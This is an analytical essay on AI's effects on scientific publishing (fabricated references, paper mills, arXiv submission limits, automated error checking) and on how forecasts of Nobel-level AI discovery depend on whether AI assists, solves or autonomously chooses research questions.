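If 64% of the findings in a literature are true, the chance that three picked at random are all true is 26%, and if only 14% are true, it is about 0.3%. Experienced scientists do better because they know which laboratories and methods to trust. An agent such as Kosmos, which reads papers in bulk, needs some equivalent of that knowledge, because polished writing is no longer a sign that a paper is reliable.

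Fabricated references can spread through Google Scholar, which lists some works only because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries with no real publication behind them. An author or agent who looks up a fake reference may therefore find an entry and take it as confirmation that the work exists. Language models are also trained on the open archives that contain the fakes, so future models could reproduce them.

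Existing checks remove only a minority of fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check references. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published version. Topaz found that 98.4% of the affected papers in his audit had been neither corrected nor retracted. He is especially concerned about review articles because doctors' treatment guidelines depend on them. Review articles contain about 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles.

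References generated by language models also affect who gets credit. Real scientists named in fabricated references have on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a similar finding that when a model suggested references from memory, about 90% of those that existed were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. Letting a model search the web reduces fabrication and may also reduce this bias, as Bing's chatbot seems to have done for arXiv's readers.

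### Submission limits, bans and disclosure

Archives and publishers have mostly responded by restricting what people can submit. In 2025 arXiv began accepting computer science review articles and position papers only after peer review. On 1 October 2026 it limited every submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at once, with rejected papers counting towards the total (Avasthi, 2026). Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

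It is too early to know whether the limit works, but it has clear gaps. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a large group of coauthors can take turns. About 20,000 people submitting two papers each would also match September's record. A limit on prolific submitters also does little about fabricated references, which Zhao and colleagues found disproportionately in papers by small teams with few or no earlier publications.

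Avasthi objects to the principle. She argues that a scientist with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and that the new limit ties the pace of publication to the number of volunteer moderators. She is right that the limit holds back productive researchers. But if an archive accepts everything, readers have to sort through the papers instead, and their attention is limited too.

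PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone, according to Ide and Nakayama (2026) in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*. The rule is easy to apply, but a paper mill can move to one of the other data sources that Spick and colleagues identified. They also fear that continued abuse will make researchers reluctant to share data, which would hurt honest scientists most. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, prefer to help editors, reviewers and readers recognise formulaic papers, whatever data they use.

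Disclosure rules have achieved little. Blake (2026), in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*, cites an analysis of 75,172 papers published since 2023, of which only about 0.1% disclosed any use of AI, at a time when a large share of scientists used it. Authors gain nothing by disclosing and may fear a harsher review, and editors cannot reliably detect undisclosed use. Blake also reports that in November 2026 more than 100 university presses signed a charter that commits them to rigorous peer review and to keeping human judgement central to their use of AI, though it does not supply the reviewers this would require.

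The best evidence that rules can help comes from genomics, which also once produced many findings that nobody could reproduce. Spick and colleagues report that the field adopted much stricter thresholds for significance, combined data from many studies and had researchers register their plans before seeing the results. In the example of 100,000 hypotheses, a threshold 100 times stricter would let only about 50 false hypotheses pass. If larger samples kept the power at 80%, 94% of the positive results would be true.

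A public register of AI-generated hypotheses would apply the same idea to agents. Developers would register each hypothesis before testing it, so that readers could later see how many had failed. Any correction for multiple tests needs this number, which the NHANES papers did not provide. But a register only works if people can't run the tests first and then register only the successes.

### Could automated checking leave the literature cleaner?

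The literature contained plenty of errors before AI, and hardly anyone had time to look for them. Software can now check every paper, new or old, including on a scale nobody could manage by hand, as with Topaz's 125 million references.

The most encouraging figures come from mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes using AI to search arXiv papers for counterexamples, cases in which a claim in the paper turns out to be false:

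| Worst problem found | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| A gap in the wording, with a clear intention | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Many mathematicians have told Gehrunger that they now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which could explain the improvement. The last row is the least certain, because 1.5% of 137 is only two papers, compared with about eight at the earlier rate. The check may also make the newer papers look more reliable than they are. If authors use models similar to Gehrunger's, they will remove the errors that his model can find and leave the ones it can't.

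Formal proof avoids this problem because a proof checker does not overlook the same errors as a language model. A proof checker would have caught the sign error that made OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts. Outside mathematics, programs can confirm that a reference exists or that a paper's code runs and produces the published numbers.

However, even a checker that is usually right can raise mostly false alarms when fabricated references are rare. At the rates Topaz reports, the papers in his audit contained perhaps 2,600 to 4,100 fabricated references. A program that wrongly flagged 0.1% of 125 million references would produce 125,000 false alarms, and a journal that acted on every automatic warning would accuse many innocent authors. His team therefore added several stages of checking, including human reviewers, and reached an accuracy of 91%.

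Some errors can't be detected from the paper alone. A false link between blood pressure and depression can come from real data, correct code and genuine references when many other tests went unreported. An AI reviewer can flag a study as formulaic, but only new data can show whether its result was due to chance. Automated checking is therefore likely to reduce errors in mathematics and references, while fields that depend on statistical associations could still get worse.

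### Which risks need autonomous production?

The damage measured so far came almost entirely from people using tools. Customers bought papers from mills, authors pasted in references without looking them up, and researchers picked their variables from NHANES. Keeping humans in charge of science, as the instrument view recommends, would not have prevented any of this. Requiring a named author to answer for each paper evidently deters such behavior only weakly.

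Autonomous production would make some of these risks much larger. A person who writes formulaic papers still has to choose a topic and submit each one, which limits how many bad hypotheses reach a journal. A system like FARS could write about 3,500 papers a year without anyone reading them. If agents also based their next studies on their own unchecked results, an early false finding could shape a series of papers before a person noticed. If the same model wrote the papers, reviewed them and read them for new ideas, its mistakes could go uncaught at every stage.

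One advantage agents have over human researchers is that software can record every test an agent runs. People forget their failed analyses or prefer not to mention them. A journal that required an agent's complete log with each submission could see whether a result came from the only test run or was the best of 28,000.

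## What does a forecast of Nobel-level AI discovery mean under each picture?

A complete log of an agent's decisions would also help settle forecasts about AI in science, because most of them don't specify which decisions the AI has to make. In October 2026 Anthropic published a survey in which 91% of its staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, meaning a finding judged as important as those that win Nobel Prizes, whether or not it receives one. The 91% could include people who hold the instrument view as well as people who hold the autonomy view.

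### What the forecasters said

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 Anthropic employees with 10,980 US adults, whom the polling company Morning Consult surveyed in August. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary by 박정환, respondents saw eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. They had to consider only what would be technically possible, not whether anyone would use AI for it.

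That standard works for emails but is odd for the last task, because most skilled scientists never make a Nobel-level discovery. One respondent might have imagined an AI as good as a Nobel laureate, and another an AI as good as an ordinary scientist, who is very unlikely to win a Nobel Prize.

Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues excluded these answers, so the 39% corresponds to roughly 31 to 34% of everyone asked. In a second poll of 7,613 adults in late September, the figure was 44%, the largest change on any question. These figures are the shares of respondents who said yes, not probabilities. If every employee had thought such an AI was 60% likely by 2030 and answered accordingly, 100% of them would have said yes.

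Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Marcus's *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* treats this as a promise and sets it beside Elon Musk's missed deadline for a million robotaxis. That is a little unfair, since Amodei added that such AI could take much longer. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* quotes the essay's vision of AI that can "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do" and fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In February 2026 Amodei said he was 90% confident of getting a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. This is compatible with his earlier forecast, because 2026 was the earliest date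 he thought possible.

In October 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, takes the 2028 goal to mean AI that can handle entire research projects on its own.

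On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own metrics, it had reached its intern goal (Fortune, 2026). By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company defines an intern as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system fits comfortably within the instrument view because people still decide what needs doing. Meeting the first deadline is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI will meet the second.

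Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most specific forecast. In *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he predicts that in April 2027 "a team of humans and an AI system" will make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize. He doesn't expect AI to be able to design its own successors without people until December 2028, so he seems to expect human-AI teams to make Nobel-level discoveries well before AI is fully autonomous.

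Outside forecasters answered a different question, which helps explain why they sound much more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions, said 2047. An AI could make a string of great discoveries in chemistry and still miss this milestone because it was a mediocre negotiator. A panel member could therefore answer 2050 and, without contradiction, agree with Anthropic's staff about Nobel-level discovery.

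The panel does contradict some of the company leaders' broader claims. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That level of ability is close to the panel's milestone, but Amodei's date is two decades earlier.

### Three events behind one phrase

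"Nobel-level AI discovery" can refer to any of these events:

1. **Assisted discovery:** people make a Nobel-level discovery with an AI instrument.
2. **AI solution:** AI finds the answer to a question that people set.
3. **Autonomous discovery:** AI chooses the question and carries the research programme through.

Nobel-level discovery assisted by AI has already happened, if the share of the 2024 chemistry prize awarded for AlphaFold counts. Arguably, though, that prize was for an instrument rather than a discovery made with it. Manyika also mentions that year's physics prize, but it is a poor example of a discovery made with AI, because Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield won it for work on neural networks that helped make AI possible.

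AI has produced solutions of this importance in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture settled a question that had occupied specialists for years. Levent Alpöge steered Claude towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is even more famous. Independent mathematicians confirmed that proof with several proof checkers in November 2026. In the sciences that have a Nobel Prize, no AI solution has been nearly as important. Ripasudil's effect on cells in a dish and an enzyme system with no known function are useful but much smaller finds.

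Nobody has yet seen an AI make a Nobel-level discovery on its own. Agents that picked their own questions have produced papers of about workshop standard, or results that people are still reviewing.

When Anthropic ran its survey in August 2026, assisted discovery was already familiar, AI solutions in mathematics were still two months away, and autonomous discovery had not yet happened. Anthropic asked when AI would be able to make the discovery, which on a plain reading excludes assisted discovery. Respondents had to guess whether an AI that answers someone else's question would count.

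### One imagined discovery, made in three ways

Suppose that in 2029 a study shows that an enzyme from a common gut bacterium triggers most cases of Parkinson's disease. Other laboratories confirm it, and specialists compare it to the finding that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, which won the 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. The discovery is the same in each of the following cases, but humans and AI divide the work differently.

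**A neurologist uses AI as a tool.** She has suspected for years that her patients' disease starts in the gut, because many of them have digestive trouble long before they develop a tremor. She asks an AI model which bacterial enzymes could alter the protein that clumps in patients' brains, tests the ten best candidates and finds the one responsible.

**Agents receive the question.** A charity asks a team of agents what starts Parkinson's disease and gives them patient records and time in a robotic laboratory. The agents propose that the disease starts in the gut, choose the experiments and identify the enzyme involved. People approve the animal studies and check the conclusion.

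**Agents choose the question.** A research institute tells its agents to do valuable work in biology. While studying how bacteria digest fibre, they notice the enzyme, suspect a link with Parkinson's disease and drop two other projects to pursue it. They choose each of the next six studies, and people intervene only to keep the work safe and within budget.

The table applies the wording of each forecast to the three cases and ignores its deadline:

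| Forecast | Neurologist uses a tool | Agents receive the question | Agents choose the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery (Sacher and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| A team of humans and an AI system, with a later prize (Clark) | Only if the tool counts as part of the team | Yes, once it wins | Doubtful, as people were hardly part of the team |
| AI that performs and directs nearly all of biology (Amodei) | No | No, because people directed it | Good evidence, but from only one discovery |
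| An automated researcher for entire projects (OpenAI) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Better than leading professionals in all non-physical occupations (Forecasting Research Institute) | No | No | No |

The survey question and OpenAI's goal would be judged the same way whether the agents were given their research question or chose it themselves, so neither helps decide between the instrument view and the autonomy view in the cases where those views disagree most. Clark's forecast is unusual because too much autonomy would make it false.

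The discovery would come too late for Clark's April 2027 deadline. It would also be weak evidence about whether OpenAI met its March 2028 deadline, because a paper from 2029 doesn't necessarily show what the company's systems could do a year earlier.

A forecasting platform could make its question seem more objective by tying it to the prize itself, but a question about a discovery in 2029 might then stay open until 2050. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren waited more than 20 years for their prize for discovering the ulcer bacterium. The science prizes also go only to people, so the announcement would look much the same whether the neurologist won for her own discovery or the institute's director won for one made by the agents.

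### How one person can give a high forecast and a low one

Someone can be almost certain of assisted discovery and still doubt autonomous discovery. To see how, count each event as having happened if the AI did at least that much, so that an autonomous discovery counts as all three. Then:

P(autonomous) = P(assisted) × P(AI solution, given assisted) × P(autonomous, given AI solution)

All the numbers below are invented. They are two people's forecasts for the natural sciences by the end of 2030:

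| Invented forecaster | Assisted | AI solution, given assisted | Autonomous, given AI solution | Autonomous overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 80% | 20% | 15% |
| Ben | 99% | 95% | 70% | 66% |

Ana gives an AI solution a 76% chance (0.95 × 0.8) and Ben gives it 94%, so both would probably say yes if asked whether AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But Ben thinks autonomous discovery is about four times as likely as Ana does, and nearly all of that difference comes from the last step, where AI has to choose a question worth asking.

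Ana would also give opposite answers to two surveys without changing her mind. She would say yes if the survey described agents that answer a charity's question, and no if it described agents that choose their own questions.

### What each event would mean for the pace of science

An AI instrument makes its users more productive, so the number of discoveries still depends on how many skilled users there are. Suppose 10,000 scientists each have a one in 10,000 chance of making a Nobel-level discovery each year, which gives one discovery a year on average. A tool that doubles everyone's chances raises this to two. Reaching four without a better tool would require training another 10,000 scientists, which takes a decade or more.

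AI solutions depend on the supply of good questions. OpenAI's model could draw on a large stock of open problems in mathematics. If AI works through such a stock faster than people add to it, progress eventually slows to the rate at which people think of new problems worth solving. Biology is less likely to run out of questions, because people can easily ask what causes each of thousands of diseases, but the laboratory work needed to answer them takes longer.

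An autonomous discoverer is different because its owner can copy it. If one copy has a one in 1,000 chance of a Nobel-level discovery each year, it would take about 1,000 years on average to make one. Ten thousand copies would make about ten a year, and starting them would require computers and money but not a decade of training. The third event therefore matters much more than the others for long-range forecasts. A single autonomous discovery could still be a fluke from a system with a one in a million chance, so the rate of discovery matters as much as whether one has happened.

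Copies would still have to share laboratories. If robotic laboratories could serve only 500 of those 10,000 copies, the expected number of discoveries would fall from ten a year to one every two years.

Amodei's forecast for biology implies progress about ten times as fast as today. Under the speed-up formula, AI would have to speed up work that takes at least 90% of research time, even if it made that work instantaneous. He acknowledges that cells and animals grow at their own pace. So his forecast requires much more than autonomous discovery. Experiments and trials would also have to be far fewer or faster.

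Zhou (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that agents inside Anthropic spend 80% of their time waiting for people to reply. If they never had to wait, the same agents could do up to five times as much work. A company that removed the people would gain that much only if their replies added nothing. That may be nearly true of replies that just grant permission, but not of a warning that the agent is solving the wrong problem.

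### What would be left for scientists to do

With assisted discovery, scientists keep their jobs but need new skills. Clark reports that very experienced people have become more valuable at Anthropic because the company is now limited less by what people can do than by which projects they can imagine. The hypothetical neurologist is valuable for the same reason. Anyone could have run her AI model, but few would have asked it about gut enzymes.

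If AI mostly supplies solutions, scientists will spend more of their time describing problems and checking answers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift at that company. By August 2026, agents that staff work with interactively were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now build tools to monitor agents instead, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical knowledge. Laboratories differ from software companies, but Gusev and Bernal Neira's months of reviewing suggest that scientists will also struggle to keep up with what AI produces.

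This could be hard on beginners. According to Zhou, entry-level positions fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hiring. Doctoral students learn to judge research partly by doing the routine analyses that agents now do well. If laboratories stop giving students that work, it isn't clear how the next generation will develop the judgement that the instrument view relies on.

Autonomous discovery would change who can do science. A patients' association with enough money could start a research programme without employing any biologists. People would still have to decide which programmes get laboratory time, what risks to patients are acceptable and whether to believe the results. That work is closer to what a funder or regulator does than to what most scientists do now, and it would need far fewer people per discovery.

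### Why Anthropic's staff and the public disagree

Part of the gap could come from how people read the question. Suppose everybody in both groups had Ana's beliefs. Those who thought of an AI solution would say yes, and those who thought of autonomous discovery would say no. If staff mostly thought of AI solutions and the public mostly thought of autonomous discovery, 91% of staff and 39% of the public could say yes without any disagreement about the future.

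That can't be the whole explanation, because the groups also disagree when the question is clearer. On average, employees expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while working members of the public expected 28%. People know what their own work consists of, so the employees really do expect faster progress.

Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ mainly in their experience of AI. They largely agreed on what AI can do now, and they saw much the same link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. But among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. Someone who has seen AI speed up programming this much may well expect it to do the same for biology.

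Experience at Anthropic is a better guide to some fields than to others. Staff mostly see AI do work on a computer, much of it software that they can test within minutes. They know more than the public about how quickly models improve, but most have no special knowledge of how long it takes to establish the cause of a disease. People who expected rapid progress were also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, so some would have said yes even before they saw the company's agents.

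Staff also have a stake in the answer, because their employer does well if AI does, and optimistic forecasts help AI companies raise money. This is a good reason to discount a chief executive's public statements, but a weaker reason to discount an internal poll, which Anthropic says is neither a plan nor an official forecast. Insiders also warn about AI. Clark, for example, writes that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done elegantly, and that AI could plausibly kill everyone.

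The public's feelings about AI may also affect its forecasts. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that Americans increasingly worry that AI will erode human abilities and prove uncontrollable, while AI insiders are far more optimistic. But a person who thinks AI is uncontrollable presumably also thinks it will be powerful, so the 61% who did not expect a Nobel-level discovery are not necessarily the most worried.

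The staff's forecast looks good for AI solutions, since some appeared in mathematics within two months. Nothing comparable yet supports the same confidence about autonomous discovery or AI solutions in biology.

### A forecast that separates the three events

A better survey would ask for three probabilities, with the same opening each time:

*What is the probability that, by 31 December 2030, someone will have published a discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine that at least six of nine independent specialists, voting in 2035, consider as important as a typical Nobel-winning discovery of the past 30 years, and for which:*

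1. *the discoverers used AI for a step they could not have completed without it?*
2. *a complete log shows that AI supplied the key hypothesis and chose the experiments that tested it?*
3. *the log also shows that AI chose the question from a whole discipline, such as biology, and decided what to study next at least five times, while people intervened only over safety, law and cost?*

The five-year delay gives other laboratories time to repeat the work and avoids waiting decades for a prize. If mathematics were included, the second question would already have an answer. Requiring a whole discipline excludes narrow systems like the yeast laboratory at Chalmers.

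Specialists could still disagree about which hypothesis was the key one. A developer could also start 1,000 autonomous programmes and publish only the one that worked, so for the third question, developers should have to register each programme before it starts and report how many failed. One success in three programmes and one in 1,000 would both count as a yes, but one in three would justify much higher expectations of what the next copy will find.
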